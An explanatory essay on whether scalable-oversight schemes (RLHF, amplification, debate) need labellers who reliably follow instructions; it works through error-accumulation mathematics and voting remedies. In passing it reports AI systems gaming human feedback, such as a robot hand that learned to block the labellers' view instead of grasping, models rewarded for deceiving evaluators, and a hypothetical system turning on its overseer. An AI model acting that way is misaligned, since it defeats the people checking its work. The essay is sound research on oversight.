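# Does scalable oversight need labellers who reliably follow instructions?

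## The claim and the distinction it rests on

Scalable oversight means supervising AI models on tasks that people could not judge unaided. Even the most ambitious methods need people, mostly labellers, who are paid to rate, compare, write or check model outputs under written instructions. Developers use their answers as training data. In 2022 Beth Barnes, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), claimed that the more elaborate kinds of oversight cannot start until labellers reliably read and follow those instructions. That is hard to disagree with, but she also made the contentious claim that some other ways of improving human data, such as hiring better educated labellers, do not count as scalable improvements.

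### How labellers' judgements train a model

Developers ordinarily use labellers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, the developer shows labellers a model's outputs, typically two replies to the same message, and each labeller marks the better one. Second, the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that gives each reply a numerical score, to match the labellers' choices as closely as possible. Third, the original model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the original model towards replies with high scores, often with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model replaces the labellers in this third step, and it has learned their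 mistakes as well as their sound judgements.

The arrangement works because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core intuition behind the method. According to the same book, the method still involves highly detailed instructions and costs of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

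People's ability to judge work is also limited. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018, *AI safety via debate*) sort tasks by how much a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. They cannot perform others but can recognise good performance, as with a backflip by a robot with an unnatural body. They can neither perform nor judge a third kind, because the answer is too hard to follow or has a flaw too subtle to spot.

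RLHF has no provision for that last group. Labellers asked to mark the better reply will still mark one, and the model learns to produce whatever looks right to them. Casper and colleagues describe an attempt to use human feedback on two-dimensional images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned instead to move between the viewer and the object, because the labellers could not tell this apart from reaching it. They also cite work in which people checking a model's summaries without a time limit missed over half of the critical errors.

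### What amplification and debate add

Amplification deals with a question that is too big by making it smaller. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, let the person call on several copies of the model under training. Suppose the question is whether a hundred-page lease lets the tenant leave after a year without a penalty. A labeller can hardly judge a bare "yes" from the model without reading the whole lease. She can, however, ask the model for smaller things:

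1. Which clauses deal with leaving early? Clauses 14 and 62.
2. What does clause 14 provide? The tenant may leave after twelve months, with two months' notice.
3. What does clause 62 provide? A tenant who leaves under clause 14 loses the deposit.

Then she puts the pieces together. The tenant can go, but it costs the deposit, so the answer is no.

The developer records the question, every subquestion with its answer, and the final answer. One model, the "human predictor", learns from these records to imitate how the labeller chose subquestions and combined their answers. The predictor then works through many more questions with the help of the main model, which answers the subquestions. The main model learns from the results to give the final answer directly. As it improves, its better subanswers let the predictor handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well,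 the end product approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the labeller.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the procedure has no external measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the labeller divides a question and combines the answers to its parts. This is the procedure's attraction, but it also makes the labeller's conduct very important. If the labeller habitually forgets to ask about the second clause of a question, the predictor learns to leave it out too.

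Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hard-coded algorithm decomposed them in place of a person. The method needed tens of thousands of sample decompositions, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The experiments also assumed perfect execution, because an algorithm never skips part of an instruction.

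In debate, two models argue against each other over the whole question. Each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who won. Training rewards a model only for winning. In the lease case, one model would say yes and cite clause 14, the other would say no and cite clause 62, and the labeller would read two clauses instead of a hundred pages. The judge was a person in the original proposal, but more recent work, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), also allows the judge to be a weaker model.

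Irving and colleagues illustrate the judge's task with a debate about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model replies that the passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The right verdict changes with each statement, so a judge who stopped reading after the passport objection would reward the wrong model. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction for the judge along the lines of "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The scheme therefore depends on the judge following a written instruction. It also depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

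The labeller's job therefore varies a good deal between schemes. The last two rows of the table are tasks that Barnes had in mind alongside amplification and debate.

| Scheme | What the labeller has to do |
|---|---|
| RLHF | Read two replies and mark the better one by the written standard |
| Amplification | Divide a question, put the parts to a model, read its answers, combine them |
| Debate | Read both sides to the end and award the win by the stated rule |
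| Review of critiques | Decide whether an objection to an argument is a good one |
| Work with tools | Run a program that hunts for inputs on which a model fails, or read the output of an interpretability tool, which shows something of a model's inner workings |

A labeller who skims the two replies in RLHF still produces a label, which may well be right, but skimming in amplification may produce a record in which the labeller never divides the question in a useful way.

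### Barnes's proposal and her comment

Barnes had run experiments of this sort herself. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), she and Paul Christiano reported human debate experiments at OpenAI in 2020, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

In early 2022 Barnes entered a business idea, "High-quality human data", in a competition run by the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's philanthropic fund. *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022) invited suggestions on 27 February for projects the fund might help launch, with entries due by 7 March (Future Fund, 2022). The competition drew close to a thousand entries, and Barnes's was among the winners listed on 24 March in *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022).

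In the entry, Barnes called for a company that would put data quality ahead of cost, follow complex instructions and return results quickly enough to fit researchers' workflow. She wrote that most proposals for aligning advanced AI need human data on complex tasks, such as evaluating a critique of an argument, breaking a hard question into easier subquestions, and examining the outputs of interpretability tools. Some research teams were managing their own contractors because existing suppliers, including Surge and Scale, did not fully meet their needs. A good supplier would free up top researchers' time. It could also build capacity for "crunch time", when somebody might need a moderately large amount of human data very quickly, or very reliable checking of a large volume of tool output.

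Later in 2022 Barnes returned to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, in a comment on a write-up of interviews with alignment researchers about the data they needed. She was glad that Surge was by then mostly meeting those needs. She then discussed the worry that better human data might only patch the alignment problems of current models and do nothing for later, more capable ones.

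She answered that enhanced forms of human feedback need a minimum level of quality. Unless people reliably "actually read and follow the instructions", researchers will not be able to set up amplification, or any other scheme in which people interact with models in non-trivial ways. She wanted quality to be high enough that researchers could easily try one such scheme after another. She distinguished this from hiring workers who know more. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, may mark common misconceptions as truthful where more educated workers correctly mark them as false. Switching to the more educated workers would fix the labels, but she did not regard that as "a scalable sort of improvement".

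Barnes did not explain why. The most natural reason is that hiring educated workers only removes errors that education prevents. Once a model's answers go beyond what those workers know, their education no longer helps, and the developer has to find still better educated workers, until there are none. But reading and following instructions is useful however capable the model is, because every scheme in the table has instructions.

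Casper and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They sort the problems of RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better methods within RLHF could address, and "fundamental" ones, which would take some other approach. They put inattention, time pressure, corner-cutting encouraged by payment per item, and common misconceptions under a single tractable heading, and tasks too hard for people to evaluate under the fundamental heading. Barnes splits the tractable heading in two. She treats careful execution as a precondition of the advanced schemes, and the correction of misconceptions as what the sceptics call patching. The two classifications are compatible because Casper and colleagues are asking what RLHF can fix, while Barnes is asking which fixes will still be useful later.

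### Three causes of one wrong label

The distinction is between three kinds of labeller error. In an execution error, the labeller does not follow the instruction as given, because of inattention, misreading or a shortcut. In a misconception error, the labeller follows the instruction but relies on a false belief. In a difficulty error, the labeller follows the instruction and relies on no false belief, but the task is too hard for them to judge.

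In the lease example, the labeller could wrongly answer "yes, the tenant can leave without a penalty" because of any of three kinds of error, and the developer would receive the same "yes" each time. It would be an execution error if her instructions told her to ask about every clause the model listed, but she stopped after asking about clause 14. It would be a misconception error if she asked about both clauses but set clause 62 aside because she wrongly believed that an earlier clause in a contract always outranks a later one. It would be a difficulty error if the lease were more complicated, with clause 62 referring to a formula in an appendix that depended on four defined terms, and she worked through all of it in good faith but could not see that the tenant would lose the deposit.

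These errors need different remedies. A log of which subquestions she asked would immediately reveal the skipped clause, but it would not help with the false belief about contracts. A labeller with some legal training would not hold that belief. Judging the appendix would require more help than either of these, perhaps another round of subquestions or an opposing model that points to the decisive line. Scalable oversight exists to remove difficulty errors, and according to Barnes, execution errors prevent it from getting started.

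Casper and colleagues write a piece of feedback as *y* = *f*(*H*, *x*, *ε*), where *H* is the person, *x* the output under review and *ε* random noise. An occasional lapse of attention is part of *ε*, but a false belief is part of *H* and recurs every time an output involves it.

These kinds of error overlap more than their definitions imply. An instruction can be too complicated for the person who has to follow it, and then a failure to follow it is partly a matter of difficulty. Hiring better educated people may also bring in more careful readers, which would reduce two kinds of error at once, and nobody could tell which reduction helped. Misconceptions can also affect the advanced schemes. Christiano and colleagues remark that combining the answers to subquestions usually involves both facts and value judgements, so a labeller who follows every instruction can still bring a false belief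 to the last step. Barnes's minimum is necessary for the schemes, but she did not claim that it is sufficient.

### What "minimum" could mean

Barnes made her claim in a single paragraph, and its key word admits of more than one reading.

On the strongest reading, amplification and debate do not work at all if labellers' rate of correct execution falls below some threshold. Her wording suggests this reading, since she refers to a "minimum level" and to not being able to set the schemes up at all. Compounding errors could produce such a threshold, because a small error rate at each of many steps can make failure nearly certain. If this reading is right, getting labellers past the threshold is very valuable, and making them more reliable after that is much less so.

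Alternatively, labeller quality may matter by degrees. Each additional error would make the scheme less accurate, with no special threshold, and the "minimum" would just be the point where a given researcher decides the results are too poor to use. Nobody could then say in general that labellers are good enough. The sensible question would be how much another percentage point of labeller quality costs and how much it improves the results, compared with spending the same money on a better model or interface.

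Or the claim may be about researchers' time. A determined team can get decent data from almost any group of labellers if it writes better instructions, tests people, lets many of them go and checks the remaining labellers' work by hand. But this takes months that the team could have spent studying oversight. When a trial of amplification fails with careless labellers, the team also cannot tell whether the method failed or the labellers didn't follow it.

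The text best supports the reading about time. The proposal mentions freeing up researchers, speed, and making good data "less annoying" to gather, and the comment's stated aim is for schemes to be "easy" to implement. This is also the most modest of the three readings, and the least relevant to whether oversight will still work with far more capable models. The hard threshold, if it exists, would be the important discovery. An experiment could in principle look for it by varying the share of correctly executed steps and measuring whether the scheme's accuracy drops abruptly or gradually.

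### Hilton's different view

In the post *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (10 August 2022), Jacob Hilton, another alignment researcher, gives ordinary labelling errors more weight than Barnes did. He proposes framing outer alignment, the question of whether the training objective favours the behaviour people want, as a problem of data quality. On this framing, outer alignment is solved if the training data correctly favour aligned behaviour over unaligned behaviour, and a problem arises when errors in the data cause training to favour an unaligned model.

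People in the field usually worry about difficulty errors, and Hilton grants that they have good reason to, because such errors reward a model specifically for deceiving its evaluators and get worse as models become more capable. Yet he thinks that more mundane faults in the data could still lead to catastrophe. He argues that if researchers had a perfect scalable method but the people applying it did so incorrectly, the outcome might be no better than if nobody had used the method.

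Hilton thinks the right response depends on how much data the final system will need. If it needs a lot, developers must delegate. They then have to choose whom to trust with which task, guard against people who insert errors on purpose, run quality control, pay in ways that encourage care, and design training materials and interfaces that make mistakes less likely. A commenter gave the example of Google, which employs thousands of raters to evaluate its search results and trains them on a 200-page handbook. If the system needs little data, developers can scrutinise every item, and may even want to involve the public in choosing them. Hilton expects a mixture in practice, with a larger set of rougher data and a smaller set of better data. His general question is therefore how likely alignment is for a given trade-off between the quality and quantity of data.

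He does not settle how much careful data is needed, but several considerations suggest a small amount. Larger models learn from fewer examples, careful data may matter only in the last rounds of training, and models might themselves do most of the reasoning about what is good for people. In the limit, the instruction "be intent aligned" (try to do what your users intend) contains very little information for a model able to understand it.

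However, reinforcement learning uses data inefficiently. Models trained from scratch have needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games very well. Approaches that rely on the model's own reasoning may be unstable, and a model that knows exactly how its evaluation works may be better able to exploit it. Developers may also feel safer supervising particular tasks directly, which takes more data as the tasks become harder and more specialised.

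The sharpest objection in the comments was that outer alignment is not a data quality problem. The commenter wrote that one could as well call it a cosmic ray problem, since the right cosmic rays striking the processor would also produce an aligned model. Unlimited perfect labels might produce a model as aligned as a human on the kinds of input it was trained on. But nobody can obtain such labels, and the model might still go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. A real solution works with data that people can get, and finding one takes clever design of the data and the model together.

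Hilton replied that for a generic objective such as reinforcement learning the equivalence holds by definition, because outer alignment means that some aligned policy earns more reward on the training data than any unaligned one. He conceded that good data do not guarantee good behaviour on new inputs, but saw this as a general objection to separating outer alignment from robustness. He also conceded that his framing is less helpful if alignment turns out to need little data, but argued that even a perfect theoretical solution would need people to implement it. The commenter allowed that some dataset could probably make up for even a badly chosen architecture, but insisted that this does not work in real life. Hilton answered that amplification and debate both use generic objectives, and that neither would work in practice "without sufficiently high data quality".

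The objector is right that defining a dataset that would train an aligned model does not tell us how to obtain its labels. But the point about implementation still holds, because it does not depend on any particular view of outer alignment, and it is very close to what Barnes said. Barnes and Hilton differ over what is needed beyond the minimum. Barnes treats reliable execution as a prerequisite for research on better schemes, while Hilton is thinking of the training run that finally matters, where any error that makes an unaligned model more likely counts, whether it came from carelessness or a common misconception.

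Hilton and his critic disagreed about how much human feedback would be needed, which affects how much either of them should care about a large, reliable workforce. The critic hoped to get by with under a few hundred hours. Hilton shared the intuition that little might be needed in the end, but noted that recent RLHF projects had already used thousands of hours. Hilton also thought developers could afford to spend upwards of 1% of total training costs on alignment, enough for over a hundred times more data. A handful of researchers could do a few hundred hours of labelling themselves. If that were enough, the final training run would not need the company Barnes proposed, though the experiments leading up to it still might.

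## How execution errors accumulate over many steps

A labeller who mislabels one reply in a hundred is good by the usual standards of RLHF, because each label is independent and the reward model learns mostly from the other ninety-nine. She needs to be more reliable in amplification, because its steps depend on one another. If she forgets clause 62 of the lease, her final answer is wrong even if she did everything else well.

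### A single task of many steps

Suppose she makes an error at any given step with probability *p*, so that she gets the step right with probability 1 − *p*. If errors at different steps are independent, she gets two steps right with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *N* steps right with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

At *p* = 1% this comes to 9.6% for 10 steps and 63% for 100.

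| Error rate per step | At least one error in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because, when *p* is small, the chance that a task fails depends almost entirely on *N* × *p*, the average number of errors per task. A task with one error on average fails about 63% of the time. To keep the chance of error in a hundred-step task below 10%, the labeller must make no more than about one error per thousand steps.

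The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real lapses tend to cluster. If one labeller in a hundred ignores the instructions altogether and the other ninety-nine never slip, the average error rate is still 1% per step. But if one person does each task from start to finish, only 1% of hundred-step tasks go wrong, not 63%. For a given average, the chance of failure can lie anywhere between *p* and *N* × *p* (or 100%, if that is lower). A developer therefore can't predict how many long tasks will fail from the average error rate alone. The remedy also depends on how the errors are distributed, because dismissing one person would eliminate the errors in this example but wouldn't lower the error rate if all the labellers were equally error-prone.

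The formula also assumes that any error ruins the result, but a later step can often catch an earlier mistake. In the lease example, the model's first answer listed clauses 14 and 62, so a labeller who skipped clause 62 might notice the gap when she combines the answers. If later steps catch and repair 90% of errors, the effect is the same as cutting the labeller's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that a hundred-step task fails drops from 63% to 9.5%. Reviewers make errors too, though, and they add new ones when they "correct" answers that were right. Debate includes some of this checking, provided that the judge reads the objections.

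### Christiano's reliability amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano described how combining weak decisions into a stronger one can make the result less reliable than its parts. If a procedure builds one strong decision from ten weaker ones, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and any bad one makes the final decision bad, then the final decision is bad about 10% of the time.

Errors accumulate in amplification because each round trains a model whose answers go into the next. If the failure rate starts at 0.01% and each round combines ten decisions, the rate rises to 0.1% after one round, 1% after two, 9.5% after three and 63% after four.

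Christiano's remedy, which he called reliability amplification, is redundancy. Take three copies of the decision-maker, let them discuss the problem, and have each propose an action. All three then vote on which proposals they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with most approval. If two of the three copies have gone bad, the procedure fails, but with independent failures that is rare. If only one has gone bad, everything depends on whether the two good copies can recognise a good proposal better than chance would. (The failures Christiano had in mind were more sinister than skipped clauses. He imagined a system that turns against its overseer with some small probability. The arithmetic is the same.)

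In the simplest case each step has one right answer and an error-free count decides by majority. Let each of three labellers err with probability *p*. Exactly two of them err with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three with probability *p*³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

if the labellers who err agree on the same wrong answer, as they must when there are only two options. An error rate of 10% becomes 2.8%, and an error rate of 1% becomes 0.03%. Over 100 steps, with a vote at each, the results are:

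| Labellers per step | 10% error each: wrong majority at a step | Failure over 100 steps | 1% error each: wrong majority at a step | Failure over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | over 99.9% | 1% | 63% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 94% | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 58% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 8.5% | below 0.001% | below 0.1% |

Taking three votes per step helps careful labellers a lot but careless ones very little. Nine careless labellers per step still do worse than three careful ones, with three times the labour. Adding labellers can therefore substitute for care, but it takes a lot of extra labour and works best when the labellers are already fairly reliable.

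Model labour is cheap, and using it to repeat each step can prevent errors even over very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. For each move, the system gave a small language model the strategy and the current position, and repeated the question in separate calls until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. A single call was wrong very roughly once in a thousand times. By the paper's formula, a three-vote lead cuts the chance of error to about one in a billion per move, or about one in a thousand over the whole puzzle, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of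 steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

The Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well, because each step has one right move and identical answers are easy to count. Voting is harder when the task is to divide a question into subquestions. Two good labellers may divide the same lease in two good ways, so their votes don't combine to defeat a third who divides it badly. Christiano saw this difficulty. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among them at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise one another's as good, no vote will get the failure rate below 1%. The copies also can't simply vote on each step when each has its own plan, because choosing one copy's first move commits the group to a plan that the others may not be able to finish. Judging others' proposals also leaves less time to work on one's own.

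One reader of the proposal raised the more basic objection that voting helps only if each copy is more likely than not to be right on the question at hand. On questions where most copies fail, a three-way vote raises a 60% error rate to 65% and a 90% rate to 97%. Suppose labellers err 2% of the time on nine tenths of the steps and 82% of the time on the rest. Their average error rate is 10%, which a three-way vote would cut to 2.8% if every step were equally hard. Here it cuts the rate only to about 9.3%, because nearly all the errors are on the hard steps, where the majority is usually wrong.

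Christiano replied that his definition excluded such cases. He assumed a decision-maker that is either good on every input or, with small probability, bad, and he treated failures on particular inputs as a separate problem. That answers the objection to the definition, but a labelling operation still has to deal with both problems. Voting removes errors that labellers make separately, but not the ones they share. When *LEAD* (2026) tested step-by-step voting on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, models converged on the same wrong move at the hard steps however many votes they cast.

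### Where a real threshold comes from

The formula for a single task gives a steep but smooth decline in success as the error rate per step rises. Over 100 steps, success falls from 90% at an error rate of 0.1% to 61% at 0.5%, 37% at 1% and 13% at 2%.

Repetition changes this. Suppose that each round of amplification combines ten decisions, any of which can spoil the result, and then runs the whole combination three times and takes a majority. Combining multiplies a small error rate by about ten, while voting roughly squares it and multiplies by three. Which effect wins depends on where the process starts:

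| Round | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 3 | below 0.001% | 86% |

The system gets more reliable each round if its starting failure rate is below about 0.35%, and above that rate it gets worse each round until it almost always fails. Christiano stated the general condition without these numbers: if combining decisions only multiplies the failure rate by some constant, and redundancy reduces it more than proportionally, then any low enough starting rate will keep shrinking. A threshold of this kind is the strongest reading of Barnes's "minimum level", and the mathematics supports it here. The exact threshold depends on the number of decisions combined, the number of votes, and how independent the failures are.

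A similar threshold appears when the vote count itself can be wrong. The formula for a majority of three assumes that the votes are always counted correctly. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician von Neumann (1952) wanted to design machines that work even though all their parts sometimes fail. Sun (2025) explains the worry in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, which is that errors might accumulate over a long chain of operations until the output has little to do with the input.

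Von Neumann's device was a component that takes the majority of three inputs. Say that the component then reports the opposite of that majority with probability *e*. If each input is wrong with probability *x*, the output is wrong with probability

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

The outputs can then feed into another layer of the same components, and so on. With *e* at 1%, an initial error rate of 10% falls to 3.7%, then 1.4%, and stays at about 1% however many layers follow. With *e* at 20%, it rises from 10% to 22%, then 27%, then 31%, and approaches 50%. The 's threshold between these two outcomes is an *e* of one in six. According to the general formula in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007), this limit is exact for circuits of three-input components in which each component's output goes to only one other. If every component errs independently at a fixed rate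 below one in six, such circuits can compute any function with bounded error. If the rate is one in six or higher, there are some functions that no such circuit can compute with bounded error.

The limit of one in six is far more lenient than 0.35% because the circuit's designer can add as much error correction as the circuit needs. People who check other checkers' work are in roughly the same position as the circuit's components, provided that the questions have yes-or-no answers and the errors are independent. Labellers who get one question in ten wrong would then be well within the limit, though correcting their errors might take more labellers than anyone could afford.

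### A person who checks a model's claim

Often one person has to decide alone whether to accept what a model says, so there is no vote to take. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model this situation and allow for the person sometimes making mistakes when checking. They start from the interactive proof, an idea in computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The classical verifier is an algorithm that carries out its checks without error. They replace the prover with a language model and the verifier with a person.

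The running example is a conference schedule that a model has marked as free of conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, and prompts the model for the relevant entries. She compares these with the records herself. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and she rejects the schedule. If the check passes, she picks another requirement. She accepts the schedule once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first.

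Let *q* be the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and let *c* be the chance that the person executes the check correctly. (Strictly, *q* is an upper limit and *c* a lower limit, and each must hold whatever has happened earlier in the review.) A false claim is sure to fail a check when the person executes it correctly and the check exposes the falsehood, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). In all other cases it might get through. So the chance that a false claim passes one check, as a real person performs it, is at most

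1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

This is *q* if the checker is perfect and 1 if the checker never executes the check correctly, in which case a pass provides no information.

The first theorem limits the person's chance of accepting a false claim to *δ*, the highest chance she will tolerate, whatever strategy the model uses, even one that adapts its answers. To get this guarantee, she keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), which raises it, and she accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*. For *δ* = 5%, the target is 20.

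The proof treats the score as a gambler's money and each check as a bet. If the claim is false, each bet has fair odds at best. A pass multiplies the score, by more when a pass is less likely, and a failure reduces it to zero. A gambler who starts with £1 and bets at these odds can't gain on average. His chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most one in twenty, because a higher chance would give him more than £1 on average.

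The second theorem gives a minimum probability that the person accepts a true claim. Let *a* be the chance that the model answers a question adequately, and suppose that *K* passed checks are enough to reach the target. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in all *K* rounds, every check passes and she accepts the claim. When *a* and *c* are the same in every round, the chance of this is at least (*ac*)ᴷ. This is the accumulation formula with an error rate of 1 − *ac* per step, but here the rounds need not be independent, because *a* and *c* must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds.

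Together, the theorems imply that adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass but also makes a true claim more likely to fail. The following example shows how much depends on *c*. It assumes that *q* = 0.5, false acceptance is capped at 5%, and the model always answers adequately (*a* = 1).

| Chance of correct execution, *c* | Checks needed | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim |
|---|---|---|
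| 1.00 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 77% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 53% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 26% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 8% |

Less careful checkers need more checks and are less likely to complete each one without a mistake. At *c* = 0.9, the score after five passes is 19.87, just short of 20, so a sixth check is needed. The number of checks hardly changes, though, so most of the drop in the chance of finishing without a mistake comes from multiplying a lower *c* by itself five to seven times.

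These figures are worst-case guarantees. Zhang and his co-authors must assume that a botched check always passes when the claim is false, and allow for it leading to a rejection when the claim is true. A real labeller may have consistent habits. One who botches a tenth of the checks, always by passing them, would accept every true claim, compared with the guaranteed 53%, and would still accept at most 2.8% of false ones. The guarantee for true claims is so much lower because it also has to cover a labeller whose mistakes fall in the worst places and a model that presents its evidence confusingly to cause those mistakes.

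For the same reason, a developer cannot infer *c* from a labelling company's accuracy figures. According to Zhang and colleagues, a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks does not establish the limit, which has to hold at every point of the review and against every strategy the model might adopt. A developer also cannot use *c* to separate carelessness from difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' model, *c* rises with effort and expertise and falls as the person has to keep more material in mind, so an expert and a careful reader could have the same *c* for different reasons.

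Care also can't make up for a weak check. With 100 requirements, a random draw may have only a one in a hundred chance of hitting the conflict, so *q* is 0.99. A labeller with *c* = 0.9 would then need 332 passed checks before accepting. A labeller who never slipped would still need 299, so perfect care saves only a tenth of the work. If only one in five of the first labeller's questions were a random draw and the rest followed up on the conversation, she would need 1,663. It is more sensible to go through all 100 requirements once, which would tell a perfect labeller for certain whether there is a conflict.

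Language models, not people, played both roles in the paper's simulations. The model acting as verifier neither ran prescribed checks nor kept a score, so the simulations do not test the theorems. They do show that a verifier's acceptance can be much more informative on some questions than on others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers without a revision and 67% of its right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, so its acceptance was not evidence that an answer was right. How often people carry out such checks correctly has not been measured.

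### When small checks beat one large check

Under the accumulation formula, dividing a big question into small ones seems to make errors more likely, since each added step is another chance to make a mistake. Dividing the work therefore helps only if it makes each step easier by enough to offset the added steps.

Zhang and his co-authors give an example from matrix multiplication, in which a person checks a model's claim that two 20 × 20 tables of numbers multiply to give a third. She can redo the whole multiplication or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check, which means multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random string of zeros and ones and comparing the results. The shortcut takes far less work and catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so *q* = 0.5. The tolerances are 5% for accepting a false claim and 10% for rejecting a true one, and both methods get the same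 total effort.

| | One complete check | Five small checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Accepts a true claim, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Meets both tolerances | No | Yes |

The complete check would always give the right answer if the person made no mistakes, but she carries it out correctly only 93.8% of the time, and a single mistake could let a false claim through. With five small checks, a false claim has to pass all five, though the guarantee for true claims is slightly lower. The number of checks has to be exactly five, because four would let through too many false claims and six would reject too many true ones.

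The advantage of the small checks, however, depends on an assumed figure for how taxing the complete check is. If that figure is halved, the complete check also meets both tolerances and has the better guarantee for true claims. Each small check must be done correctly about 99% of the time, compared with only 95% for the complete check, so decomposition relies on people being more reliable at smaller steps. An expert may do the complete check well enough to remove the advantage of splitting it up.

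### Threshold or slope

For a task of fixed length, accuracy declines steadily as labellers get less careful. Any "minimum" is therefore a cutoff that someone chooses, as Zhang and his co-authors do when they set their tolerances. In absolute terms, accuracy improves most where labellers are already good. In the worked case, moving *c* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the guarantee from 53% to 95%, while moving *c* from 0.7 to 0.8 raises it from only 8% to 26%. Better labellers can also handle longer tasks, because halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps they can take at the same risk.

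A true threshold appears when a scheme feeds its own output back in and corrects errors as it goes, as repeated amplification would have to. In that case, Barnes is right that the scheme can't start working below some level of quality, but that level differs between schemes. A debate that needs a few careful readings might work with people whose mistakes would ruin a thousand-step decomposition.

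## Errors that labellers share, and what debate theory assumes about judges

Voting can make up for careless labellers as long as they slip on different items, but it strengthens a false belief that most of them hold. Suppose a developer needs labels for 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 950 of them the labellers know everything they need to, and each labeller gets 10% wrong by slipping. The other 50 turn on a misconception that 70% of labellers hold, such as the belief that an earlier clause in a contract always outranks a later one. Labellers slip on these questions at the same rate, and a slip reverses whatever answer the labeller would otherwise have given. On average, the developer gets this many wrong labels:

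| | 950 plain questions | 50 questions with the misconception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller, 10% slips | 95 | 33 | 128 |
| Majority of nine, 10% slips | 1 | 42 | 43 |
| One labeller, no slips | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Majority of nine, no slips | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Combining nine votes removes almost every slip, but it also makes the final label more likely to reflect the misconception. On these 50 questions, nine careful labellers produce slightly more wrong labels than nine careless ones, because a labeller with a false belief who slips gives the right answer by accident. The nine careful labellers also produce more wrong labels than a single careful labeller would.

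The Condorcet jury theorem, the classical argument for majority voting, relies on voters' errors being uncorrelated, as *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) points out. Training a model on labels has much the same effect as taking a majority vote. Irving and colleagues note that supervised learning can't go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors, so the model averages out scattered mistakes but learns consistent ones.

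This is awkward for Barnes, because if a developer can remove slips by paying more labellers, reliable execution is largely a matter of budget. Paying more labellers of the same kind doesn't remove the misconceptions, so the educated workers she regarded as a patch look like the better purchase. Suppose they slip just as often, but only 20% of them hold the misconception. A majority vote of nine would then leave about 4 wrong labels in total, compared with 43 before.

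Careful labellers do have one advantage here, because their disagreements help the developer find the questions with the misconception. Nine labellers who never slip agree unanimously on all 950 plain questions and split on about 48 of the 50 with the misconception, so the developer can send those 48 to a contract lawyer. Nine labellers who slip 10% of the time split on about 631 questions. The developer could review only questions with at least three dissenters, but that would miss more than a third of the ones with the misconception. None of this works if every labeller holds the false belief.

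### Carelessness can be systematic too

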